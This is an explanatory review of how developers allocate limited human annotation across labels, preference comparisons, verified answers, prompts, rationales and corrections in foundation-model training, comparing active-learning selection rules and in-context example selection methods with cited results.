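# Allocating scarce human supervision across examples, prompts and corrections in foundation-model training

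## What human supervision buys, and how a query is chosen

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on a broad body of data, usually text, and then adapts to many uses. The initial training needs almost no human judgment, but adaptation relies heavily on people to write sample answers, choose between responses, check solutions and mark mistakes. This work is slow and expensive, so the developer has to decide which items people should see and what they should do with them. A query is one request to an annotator about one item, and the annotation budget is the limit on the total number, cost or time of queries. Research on how to choose queries is older than today's language models and is called active learning, because the developer uses the current state of the model to choose which items people label next.

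### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimization algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, attribute a model's linguistic patterns, factual knowledge and reasoning abilities to this stage.

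A pre-trained model has learned many facts but has not been trained to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, demonstrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had the fact, and the further training changed how the model used it.

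A user can also change a model's output without training it. If a prompt contains three film reviews with ratings, followed by a fourth without a rating, the model will usually continue the pattern and supply one. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call each solved case in the prompt an in-context example. The weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt.

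Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It keeps the next-token objective of pre-training but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, some of which annotators write. Annotator-written responses are expensive, and Liu and colleagues point out that qualities such as tone, safety or creativity have no single correct response to imitate. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

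Learning from preference comparisons takes advantage of this. An annotator reads two responses, A and B, to the same prompt x and picks the better. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assigns every response a hidden score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to about 0.9. Only the difference between scores matters. Developers fit a reward model to many such judgments, often by replacing a language model's output layer with one that returns a single number, then adjusting the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce responses with high scores, minus a penalty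 for moving far from its starting point. Without the penalty, training tends to lead to responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works toward the same objective without a separate reward model. At the optimum of the penalized problem, the reward of a response y equals β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Here π(y) is the response's probability under the new model, π_ref(y) its probability under the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. The prompt term cancels when two responses to one prompt meet in a comparison, which leaves a loss on the model's own probabilities. For a pair in which the annotator chose A, it is

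loss = −log σ(β [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]).

Training on this loss makes A more likely, relative to B, than it was at the start.

In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the result, so people don't need to judge the responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times and a checker scores each attempt 1 or 0. People instead supply the problems and their answer keys or tests. Liu and colleagues caution that correct attempts may be rare and that a checker usually captures only a narrow notion of quality.

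The amount of data used at each stage has changed considerably since 2022, and so has its source. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 mainly human-written examples for fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, from 2024, used roughly a million fine-tuning examples, mostly written by other models, along with a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model trained in the same order of stages. For its 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 6 trillion tokens of pre-training text, about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models and about 200,000 preference pairs. Models now write many of the examples that annotators once wrote, so human answers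 are worth paying for mainly where a model's answer would not be good enough.

### What annotators supply

The kind of thing a developer requests from a person is the supervision target. Six of them cover most of current practice.

| Supervision target | What the annotator does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Assigns a category or value to an item, such as "hateful" to a comment | The desired output for that input |
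| Preference comparison | Reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better | A judgment of relative quality, for a reward model or DPO |
| Verified answer | Solves a problem, confirms its solution or writes tests for it | A check that can score any number of attempts |
| Prompt | Writes a task or question, sometimes with a written response | A new situation to practice on and, with the response, a text to imitate |
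| Rationale | Explains an answer or a judgment, or sets out the reasoning step by step | Intermediate steps or reasons as well as the result |
| Correction | Changes a model's output, from marking a span to rewriting the whole | The place of the error and, after a rewrite, a better version |

Surveys of the field classify feedback in other ways. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) divides it into evaluative, corrective, guidance and implicit feedback, and also distinguishes feedback on a whole output from feedback on a segment. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) classifies comparisons as evaluative and natural-language comments as descriptive.

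A supervision budget covers more training when each human answer can be reused. A comparison yields at most one bit about two responses that a later version of the model may never produce again. A verified answer can be used to score new attempts for as long as the problem remains useful. Rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, fall somewhere between. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies rubrics and preference judgments as the two dominant forms of supervision where no checker exists. An expert can write a rubric once and apply it to many responses, but a person or an automated grader still has to judge whether each response meets each criterion.

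### The allocation problem and the active learning loop

Let L be the data already labeled, Q a set of possible queries, c(q) the cost of one query and B the annotation budget. Write S(L) for the performance of a model after training on L. The allocation problem is then to choose Q so as to

maximize E[S(L ∪ Q) − S(L)], subject to Σ c(q) ≤ B.

The improvement is an expectation because the answers are unknown until people provide them. Computing it directly means retraining the model once for every possible answer to every candidate, so a pool of 10,000 yes-or-no questions would take 20,000 training runs to pick a single query. Practical methods instead use a score that is easier to compute, called the selection rule, or acquisition function in the technical literature.

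Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, the standard account of the classic methods, describes the usual procedure as a cycle over a pool of unlabeled items:

1. Train a model on a small labeled set.
2. Score the items in the pool with the selection rule.
3. Send the item or items with the best scores to an annotator.
4. Add the answers to the labeled set and retrain.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the budget runs out or performance levels off.

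Language models have made every part of this cycle more flexible. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which a language model supplies the initial labels, writes items that were never in the pool, or replaces the annotator.

A toy case shows how many labels selection could save in principle. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a line, with every point to the left of an unknown threshold negative and every point to the right positive. A binary search finds the threshold with about ten labels, and the other labels follow from it. Random labeling narrows down the threshold far more slowly. Real tasks are noisier and have many dimensions, so the gains are smaller. Settles trained a classifier to tell baseball posts from hockey posts in a collection of 2,000 Usenet documents. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time with uncertainty-based selection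 and 73% of the time when the documents to label were chosen at random.

Settles cites work in which active learning needed more labels than random sampling did, and concedes that publication bias may make the method look better than it is. Selecting items in batches often causes trouble because two near-duplicates can both have top scores, even though the second answer adds almost nothing to the first. Filling a batch with the highest-scoring items has often done much worse than random selection. Liu and colleagues describe methods from experimental design that score a set of comparisons as a whole, for example by the log-determinant of the set's information matrix for the reward model. This value grows little when a new comparison repeats an old one.

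The cost of supervision also varies between items and between kinds of supervision. Settles reports that accounting for this by dividing each item's score by its cost did not reliably beat random selection on several language tasks, even when the true costs were known.

### The classic selection rules

For an item x, let p(y) be the model's probability that y is the right label. The most common rule picks the item with the highest entropy,

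H(x) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

summed over all labels. Margin sampling looks only at the two most probable labels, y₁ and y₂, and picks the item with the smallest gap, p(y₁) − p(y₂).

With two labels, entropy and margin both select the item whose probability is nearest 0.5, but with three they can select different items. Given one item with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and another with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, entropy selects the second (1.09 against 0.69, in natural logarithms) and margin selects the first (0 against 0.1). Settles considers margin better suited to reducing classification errors and entropy to producing accurate probabilities, though experiments comparing them have given mixed results. Both rules depend on the probabilities the model gives, which for language models can change with the wording of the prompt.

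Query by committee replaces the single model with several, all trained on the same labeled data but different in their starting weights or in some other respect. If V(y) of the C members put label y first, the vote entropy is

VE(x) = −Σ (V(y)/C) log(V(y)/C).

The committee's disagreement score is zero when its members agree and largest when their votes spread evenly. Disputed items are useful to query because many different models can fit the labels collected so far, and labeling a disputed item rules some of them out, whatever the answer. Committees of two or three members have worked well in practice.

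Coverage rules ignore the model's doubts and try to represent the pool. The core-set method, in its greedy form, repeatedly picks the unlabeled item whose nearest labeled neighbor is farthest away:

next item = argmax over unlabeled x of [min over labeled z of d(x, z)],

where d is a distance between the items' numerical representations. This avoids near-duplicates but has a weakness for oddities, since an outlier is far from everything. Uncertainty rules have the same weakness for a different reason: a strange item can be very uncertain and yet teach the model little about ordinary ones. Density weighting counters this by multiplying an item's uncertainty score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool.

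Recent evidence with human labels suggests that selection rules yield modest gains. In the TikTok hate speech experiments in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), entropy was the selection rule that most consistently beat random choice. With human annotators, its lead across four text encoders ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points on macro-averaged F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight. The lead in the baseball and hockey example was eight points.

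### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

An entropy score does not distinguish between causes of uncertainty. For example, a committee's average prediction can be 0.5 for two different preference comparisons. In the first, every member predicts 0.5. In the second, half the members predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9. The entropy of the average prediction is 0.693 in both cases, the maximum for two outcomes. But the variance across members is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, where each member's prediction is 0.4 from the mean.

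The dispute is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove, because the members cannot all be right and an annotator's answer is evidence against some of them. The tie looks like aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the developer collects. If the two responses are equally good, the annotator's choice is nearly random and the money spent on it is largely wasted. The BALD rule (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) isolates the epistemic part by subtracting the members' average entropy from the entropy of their average prediction. This gives 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 for the tie and 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 for the dispute.

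An ordinary reward model cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because it returns one score per response and no measure of how well the data support it. *RewardUQ* (2026) covers reward models that add upper and lower confidence bounds. Papers also differ in how they use the two terms. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses the entropy of one model's prediction as its aleatoric measure and the variance across an ensemble as its epistemic one, and finds that the two work well together. But the entropy of one model's prediction does not isolate aleatoric uncertainty, since an output of 0.5 could result from a tie or from an unfamiliar input.

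*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) applies the distinction to preference training. For each prompt, the system generates 20 responses, and each member of a committee of reward models votes for the response it scores highest. Prompts with high vote entropy go to the annotator, and the committee supplies pseudo-labels (labels from a model in place of a human) for the rest. A filter also discards any pair on which the members' average entropy exceeds 0.6, so it would discard the tie above and keep the dispute.

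On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, sending the same share of prompts to the annotator at random gave a lower average win rate at every budget the two versions shared. Removing the filter made only a small difference, mostly late in training. The annotator was simulated by a reward model that always returns the same verdict on the same pair, so it never gave the random answers that the filter is meant to avoid, and the filter's value with human annotators is still unknown.

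A committee can agree on 0.5 even when the two answers are not truly tied. Members that share a pre-trained network and the same few labels may all output 0.5 because none has learned anything relevant, in which case zero variance reflects shared ignorance. A 0.5 can also hide a regular pattern among the annotators. Liu and colleagues stress that people differ in values, expertise and consistency, while the basic Bradley-Terry model treats them as interchangeable. If one group of annotators always prefers the short answer and an equally large group always prefers the long one, the pooled votes look like chance, and collecting more anonymous votes will not help. Recording who cast each vote would make much of that variation predictable.

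## How pre-training changes the value of a label

The classic selection rules were developed when models learned a task almost entirely from labels. A pre-trained model already has much of the relevant material in its weights, so a label can either teach it something that pre-training left out or elicit something that it already represents but does not yet produce on request.

### Teaching and eliciting

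Suppose a company wants a model to separate complaints from other customer emails. Pre-training text contains many complaints, so a few labeled emails may be enough to show the model which distinction the company means. Sorting the same emails by internal product code needs more labels, because the codes never appeared in the pre-training text and the model has to learn every code from labeled examples.

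Elicitation takes fewer labels because they only have to pick out one of the rules the model already represents, much as ten labels were enough to find a threshold among 1,000 points.

A pre-trained model can also tolerate more labelling mistakes. If each label has a 75% chance of being right and the errors are random, the intended rule will agree with about 75 of 100 labels and an unrelated rule with about 50, a gap of nearly four standard deviations. With only ten labels, the expected counts are 7.5 and 5, and chance can easily reverse their order. Enough noisy labels can therefore identify a rule the model already represents, whereas a model that has to learn the rule from the labels may learn the mistakes too. Systematic mistakes are harmful in both cases. If annotators tend to mark long answers as correct, more labels only add evidence for a rule about length.

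Mallen and Belrose argue in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) that fine-tuning on many real tasks mostly elicits knowledge the model already has. After training on a few dozen or a few hundred question-answer pairs, their models answered unrelated questions with nontrivial accuracy. The training pairs did not contain those answers, so the knowledge probably came from pre-training. Mallen and Belrose concede that the line between eliciting knowledge and teaching it is often unclear. The distinction also matters for other supervision targets, since a written response can contain material the model lacks, while a preference comparison usually chooses between responses the model can already produce.

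### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Mallen and Belrose tested what this means for a labeling budget. They set notional prices of $1 for a high-quality label and $0.10 for a weak one. The high-quality labels came with the datasets, and the weak ones came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small language model fine-tuned on 8,000 correct labels. They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on a separate set of high-quality labels. Labels set aside for validation also counted against the budget. The results below are averages over three yes-or-no tasks that test common sense and reading comprehension.

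| Budget | Accuracy, plain fine-tuning | Accuracy with a two-example prompt | Best share of weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

A budget of $65 buys either 65 high-quality labels or 650 weak ones. Neither is enough for training to converge, and the 650 weak labels work better. Mallen and Belrose call this the quantity-dominant regime. In the quality-dominant regime, at $4,097, the budget buys enough high-quality labels to train close to convergence, and adding weak ones doesn't help.

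In the mixed regime, weak labels produce most of the model's improvement, but each further dollar spent on them helps less, until the money would be better spent on high-quality labels. The table shows shares of labels, which are quite different from shares of money. If a developer spends the full $257, a 90% weak share means about 1,200 weak labels and 135 high-quality ones, so the money splits almost evenly. At $1,025, a 30% weak share takes only about 4% of the money. On a slightly different average over five tasks, buying no weak labels was already best at that budget.

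The two-example prompt places two solved examples before every item during fine-tuning. It added five points at a budget of $65, nothing at $257, and one or two points at the larger budgets. Both examples had weak labels, and replacing these with correct labels made little difference, although the quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a great deal. Mallen and Belrose think the prompt makes the task more salient to the model. Such an effect would be hard to explain if the labels were teaching the task from nothing.

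Active learning helped only in a narrow range of budgets. After the weak stage of training, Mallen and Belrose chose the items with the highest entropy for high-quality labeling. At a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but the standard deviations over three random seeds were two points and one point. At $1,025 and $4,097, it gave the same accuracy as choosing items at random. With active learning, annotators must also wait until the weak stage has finished.

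Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, 1,024 high-quality examples did not reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, while 256 elicited most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. This last comparison is loose because OpenAI had already trained the model to follow instructions, and the service may include its own optimizations. Still, the pattern suggests that as models grow, buying only high-quality labels becomes the best choice at smaller budgets.

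These are 2024 results with simulated annotators, on tasks that resemble a lot of pre-training text. The later TikTok experiments in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used real annotators and found a similar advantage for quantity. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled the full training pool of 24,774 comments for $28, while people labeled 3,800 for $316. Three of the four text encoders scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher on macro-averaged F1 with the GPT-5.2 labels, and the fourth scored 2.2 points lower.

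But GPT-5.2 was not a weak annotator. With 3,800 labels from each source, encoders trained on its labels performed about as well as those trained on human labels, or better. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 is closer to the case that Mallen and Belrose studied. At equal volume, encoders trained on its labels scored 0.2 to 3.3 points lower than those trained on human labels, and using it to label the whole pool roughly closed the gap. The study that used GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 trained no encoder on a mixture of human and model labels, so it does not test the mixed regime.

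### The cold start

Uncertainty sampling uses a model's probabilities to choose which items to label next, but these probabilities are unreliable when the model has been trained on only a handful of labels, which is known as the cold-start problem. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) cites experiments in which random selection beat most active learning rules for deep networks when labels were few.

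Better probabilities would not make uncertainty sampling work when labels are scarce. Hacohen and colleagues trained a network on all the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used its margins to pick difficult items for a second network that had almost no labels. The second network did even worse with these items than with ordinary uncertainty sampling, because they were too difficult for it to learn much from.

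A simple model shows why. Divide the data into an easy region, which holds a share p of the items, and a hard region, where each label reduces the error only α times as fast. After m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one,

error = p E(m₁) + (1 − p) E(α m₂).

Hacohen and colleagues give an example with E(m) = e^(−m), p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. The next easy label reduces the error by about 0.8e^(−m₁), and the next hard label by about 0.02e^(−0.1m₂). At the start, the easy label is worth 40 times as much. But its value falls much faster, and under random sampling the two become equal when the total number of labels, m, reaches ln 40/0.78, or about 4.7. After that, a hard label reduces the error more. The crossover comes this early because the example assumes very fast learning, but a similar reversal occurs for a broad class of learning curves.

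TypiClust, a rule for small labeling budgets, picks typical images to label. It first learns numerical representations of the images without labels, then groups the images into clusters. It selects the most typical image, the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbors, from each of the largest clusters that contain no labeled image. With ten CIFAR-10 labels chosen this way and a training method that also uses the unlabeled images, accuracy reached 93.2%, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection. Choosing typical images without clustering gave near-duplicates, and choosing random images from each cluster lost much of the gain.

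A developer still has to know whether a budget is low or high, and the answer varies with the dataset and the model. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes a test called SelectAL, which compares the effects of a low-budget and a high-budget rule before choosing between them. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, tried to replicate it and got inconsistent estimates and much worse performance than its inventors had reported. They propose a single score that changes gradually as labels accumulate. For a set S of labeled and selected items it is

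score(S) = (1/N) Σ U(xₙ) · max over x′ in S of k(xₙ, x′),

where U is the model's uncertainty about each of the N items in the pool and k is a similarity that falls from 1 to 0 as two items move apart. Before each round, the method rescales the model's probabilities to match its actual accuracy on some held-out labels. An early model is poor, so U comes out almost the same for every item, and the score rewards coverage of the pool. The method also sets the reach of k to the smallest distance between any two labeled items. This distance shrinks as labels accumulate, until each item covers little besides itself and uncertainty decides the choice.

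Bae and colleagues report the following average accuracy gains over random selection, in percentage points. They trained the CIFAR-10 model from scratch and used pre-trained models for the other two image datasets. MaxHerding is their earlier rule, which considers only coverage.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, low / high budget | DomainNet, low / high budget | ImageNet, low / high budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.4 / +2.5 | +1.0 / +1.5 | +1.8 / +0.9 |
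| TypiClust | +3.7 / −0.8 | +3.1 / −3.2 | +4.9 / −9.9 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 / +0.1 | +6.2 / +1.0 | +10.6 / −1.2 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 / +3.0 | +7.4 / +2.3 | +11.2 / +2.0 |

In the two pre-trained cases, margin sampling beat random selection even at low budgets, so pre-training seems to reduce the cold-start problem. Selecting for coverage still helped several times more. The distinction between low and high budgets needs some care, because Bae and colleagues set the boundaries by hand and describe the regimes partly by which kind of selection rule works best in them. All of these experiments used images.

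### Asking a language model for the first items

Another way around the cold start is to have the examples chosen by a model that needs no labels for the task. In *ActiveLLM* (Bayer and Reuter, 2024), a language model chooses which texts an annotator should label. The model receives up to 200 unlabeled texts, with instructions to think step by step and list 32 of them. Bayer and Reuter then trained BERT, a much smaller pre-trained model, on those 32 texts, using the datasets' own labels to simulate the annotator.

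Of the language models tested, only GPT-4 made choices that beat the random baseline on every task in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Its choices raised accuracy from 56.0% to 73.1% on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Most of its other gains were under five points. Mistral Large produced a slightly larger gain on WNLI, from 35.8% to 53.0%, but WNLI has two possible answers, so BERT went from well below the 50% expected from guessing to just above it. On the three-way task MNLI, no version scored far above the 33% expected from guessing, because BERT could not learn the task from only 32 texts, even when they were better chosen.

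The advantage also faded quickly. On SST-2, random selection mostly matched GPT-4 after about 100 labels. Using GPT-4's first 50 choices as a starting set for entropy sampling helped until about the same point. Each GLUE task had only one sample of texts, with five training runs, so the variation between samples is unknown. It is also unclear how the language models choose texts. Bayer and Reuter suggest that the models may recognize topics and pick a balanced set of classes, but warn that a model's account of its strategy may not match what it does.

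### When selection still pays

Choosing which examples to label is likely to help less once a model has a strong prior. If 50 random labels already bring out most of what the model knows, a perfect set of 50 cannot do much better. The gain from uncertainty sampling in Mallen and Belrose's experiments was small and brief, and the earlier BERT studies that Bayer and Reuter review had mixed results. In the TikTok experiments, no selection rule reliably beat random choice across encoders and label sources. Random selection also matched active selection in some preference-training experiments.

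Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) argue the opposite in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*. They point out that a model can represent every relevant feature and still lack the information to tell which one the developer cares about. If all the labeled examples are red squares and blue circles, the labels fit a rule about color as well as a rule about shape. One labeled blue square would show which rule the developer intends, which a hundred more red squares could not do.

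The main test was Waterbirds, a set of edited photographs in which 95% of the birds in the training data appear on the expected background, land or water. The model had to classify the bird regardless of the background, and half of the birds in the evaluation data were on the wrong background. Uncertainty sampling selected the mismatched photographs far more often than chance would. It raised average accuracy by 11 points over random selection and needed a fifth as many labels to reach the same final accuracy. The gain was nine points on photographs from wildlife cameras, two points on detecting people in photographs, and one point on Amazon reviews.

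The same networks without pre-training gained nothing from uncertainty sampling, or did worse with it. Tamkin and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate birds and backgrounds much more easily in the pre-trained networks' internal representations, which could explain why those networks were uncertain about the right photographs. The amount of pre-training data also seems to matter, since uncertainty sampling did not beat random selection on the wildlife photographs when the network was pre-trained on a smaller image collection. *Plex* (2022) also reports a benefit with large pre-trained image models, where margin sampling matched random sampling's best accuracy with roughly 20% to 30% fewer labels.

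The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their pools differed. Random selection is at its weakest on Waterbirds, where a random sample of 100 training photographs would contain about five with mismatched birds and backgrounds, while half of the evaluation depends on such cases. In the TikTok study, a language model had already filtered the pool for comments about immigration, so deliberate selection could add less. Deliberate selection is most likely to help when the pool contains rare items that distinguish between two plausible interpretations of the task, and when those items matter in use.

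This also helps reconcile Tamkin and colleagues' findings with the advice to start with typical items. A pre-trained network that already distinguishes birds from backgrounds needs a few unusual photographs to learn which of the two determines the label. In a task with hundreds of classes, like ImageNet, the first labels have to show what the classes are, and typical examples do this best.

### How much depends on the setup

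Studies comparing selection rules contradict one another even when they address the same question. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) describes three surveys that each recommended a different uncertainty-based rule as the best, and two others in which rules of a different kind performed best. One survey reported that entropy sampling beat random selection across many datasets, while two found no rule that did so consistently. When researchers repeated a large benchmark, more than half of the strategies showed no significant advantage over random selection.

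Gonsior and colleagues suspected that the experimental settings were responsible. They ran more than 4.6 million combinations of 92 datasets, 28 selection strategies, six batch sizes, three kinds of classifier and 100 ways of splitting the data and choosing the starting labels. The largest earlier grid they list had about 140,000 combinations. They conclude that two studies with different settings can agree only by chance, and report that even how a strategy was implemented in software had a surprisingly large effect on the results.

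That conclusion is too strong for at least one result. Bae and colleagues, in a different laboratory and with partly different models, also found that TypiClust helps at low budgets and loses its advantage at high ones. The warning applies more strongly to small differences, such as the two-point lead of uncertainty sampling at $257, which comes from three tasks, three seeds and one pair of models.

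## Choosing which examples to label for in-context learning

Labels can also go into a prompt as in-context examples. The model's weights then stay fixed, so there is no retrained model to score the next batch, which removes most of the active learning cycle. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) therefore choose all their examples in a single round.

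A prompt also has limited room. In *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022) fitted an average of 13.4 examples into a prompt for the models of the time. A developer who has paid for 100 labels has to leave most of them out of any one prompt, so a retrieval step picks the labeled texts most similar to the input, usually by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

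Unlike in fine-tuning, where every label affects the weights, a label used for prompting has an effect only if some input retrieves it. The best items to label are therefore those that many future inputs will retrieve and that existing labels don't cover.

### Vote-k

Su and colleagues turned this idea into a selection rule called vote-k. It starts with a graph of the unlabeled pool in which each text points to its 150 nearest neighbors. Each unselected text then votes for the texts it points to. The score of a candidate u is

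score(u) = Σ 10^(−n(v)), summed over the unselected texts v that point to u,

where n(v) is the number of v's neighbors that vote-k has already selected. A text with no selected neighbor casts a full vote, a text with one casts a tenth of a vote, and a text with two casts a hundredth. The highest-scoring candidate joins the selection, and the count starts again. Typical texts collect many votes, and the discount moves the next choice to a part of the pool that has no label yet.

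Vote-k chooses only the first tenth of the texts by vote score alone. With a budget of 100, annotators label these ten texts, and the model then answers every remaining text with the ten as in-context examples. Vote-k ranks the remaining texts by the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of its output, and divides the ranking into 100 equal groups. It discards the ten groups with the highest confidence and takes the text with the highest vote score from each of the other 90, whereas uncertainty sampling would take only the texts with the lowest confidence.

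In the original 2022 experiments, Su and colleagues tested vote-k on ten datasets, with tasks from sentiment classification to writing database queries. They mostly used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and used the datasets' existing labels instead of collecting new ones. Vote-k beat random selection by an average of 5.8 points with 18 labeled examples and 5.2 points with 100. On six of the ten tasks, 18 examples chosen by vote-k worked better than 100 chosen at random. The lead was smaller for larger models. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it fell from 7.5 points with GPT-Neo to 2.6 with the much larger GPT-3. The lead was larger when the test data came from a different source than the pool, rising from 5.5 to 9.9 points on a task about toxic comments.

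With 100 labels, vote-k's advantage over random selection depended on retrieval. When the prompt contained the labeled texts most similar to the input, vote-k led by four to nine points on three tasks. When the prompt contained labeled texts drawn at random, vote-k was 0.7 points behind on HellaSwag, one point ahead on a sentiment task and 8.2 points behind on a dialogue task. Su and colleagues think that retrieval protects against outliers, because an odd example then appears only in prompts for inputs that resemble it. That can't be the whole explanation, because vote-k still helped with 18 labels, when every prompt contained every example. Another possible reason is that a dozen texts drawn at random from a well-spread set of 100 no longer cover the pool.

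### IDEAL and its successors

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *IDEAL*, keep the graph but drop the votes and the confidence groups. They score a whole set of texts by simulating how far its influence would spread:

1. Each text points to its nearest neighbors. The weight of each link is the similarity of the two texts divided by the total similarity over all the links leaving the first text, so these weights add up to 1.
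2. The selected texts start out active.
3. Each newly active text gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbor, with a probability equal to the weight of the link.
4. The simulation stops when a round activates nothing new. The number of texts activated is the influence of the set.

IDEAL selects one text at a time, choosing whichever increases the influence most. A second text from the same cluster adds little because most of its neighbors are already active, so the method needs no separate rule for diversity. Zhang and colleagues prove that with m labels, the influence reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/m)^m of the best possible value, a share that approaches 63% as the budget grows. The guarantee covers simulated influence, not the model's accuracy.

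The 2023 experiments on IDEAL used nine datasets with budgets of 18 and 100 labeled examples. IDEAL did better than both random selection and vote-k in 17 of 18 comparisons, but vote-k's original code produced much smaller gains in these experiments than Su and colleagues had reported.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-SA*, replaced the simulation with a formula. For a selected set A, pool U and similarity s, it is

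F(A) = 2 Σ s(i, k) − Σ s(m, n),

where the first sum pairs every text i in U with every text k in A, and the second runs over all pairs within A. The first term rewards typical texts and the second penalizes redundancy. With 100 labels, the calculation took less than half a second on seven of eight datasets, while IDEAL needed several hours on most of them. The penalty is weak, however. When the method picks its eighteenth text from a pool of 3,000, the reward for each candidate adds up 3,000 similarities and the penalty only 18, so the penalty mainly decides between candidates that are almost equally typical.

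Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Verb-ICL*, argue that similarity between whole sentences is too coarse for tasks such as marking disease names in a text or translating a question into a formal query, because different parts of one sentence may need different examples. They instead match each token in the pool to the most similar token in any selected text and add up these similarities. They repeatedly select the text that raises the total most.

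These studies also tested one another's methods, so their results can be compared. The table shows how many points better than random selection each method scored on average, first with 16 or 18 labels and then with 64 or 100.

| Tests by | Vote-k | IDEAL | Sub-SA | Token coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, 2022 | +5.8 / +5.2 | | | |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | +1.7 / +1.6 | +3.1 / +3.6 | | |
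| Qian and colleagues, 2024 | +1.0 / +1.3 | −0.5 / +1.6 | +4.1 / +2.4 | |
| Bai and colleagues, 2026 | +1.1 / −0.1 | 0.0 / −0.7 | | +6.3 / +2.9 |

Every method did best in the study that introduced it, and the leads of vote-k and IDEAL shrank to about a point or less in the 2026 tests. Changes in tasks and models may explain some of this, since Bai and colleagues tested only information extraction and query writing, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. But researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The retrieval method also matters. The last row uses token-based retrieval throughout, and with their original sentence-based retrieval, vote-k and IDEAL both fell below the random baseline at both budgets. Another group still needs to test the large lead of token coverage.

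### Similarity and uncertainty

Margatina and colleagues tested more basic rules on a larger scale. They used 15 GPT and OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters on 15 classification and nine multiple-choice tasks, with 16 examples in each prompt. Choosing the examples most similar to the test input worked best. Choosing for diversity, by taking one example from each of 16 clusters, usually came second, followed by random choice and then choosing by uncertainty. With similar examples, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had a higher average classification score than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX had with random examples.

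Two further tests support the result. Performance fell sharply when the prompt contained the least similar examples instead of the most similar. It also fell on almost every dataset when Margatina and colleagues kept the similar examples but gave them random labels, so the model was using the labels as well as the familiar wording. But in a comparison on three of the models, the ranking depended on the measure, with similarity first on F1 and diversity first on accuracy.

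The comparison uses unequal annotation budgets. Random, diversity-based and uncertainty-based selection each need 16 labels for the whole test set. Similarity-based selection picks 16 examples for every input, so 1,000 inputs could require as many as 16,000 labels. Margatina and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. Similarity-based selection is practical if a large labeled pool already exists, or if the developer knows the test inputs in advance and can buy labels for similar examples.

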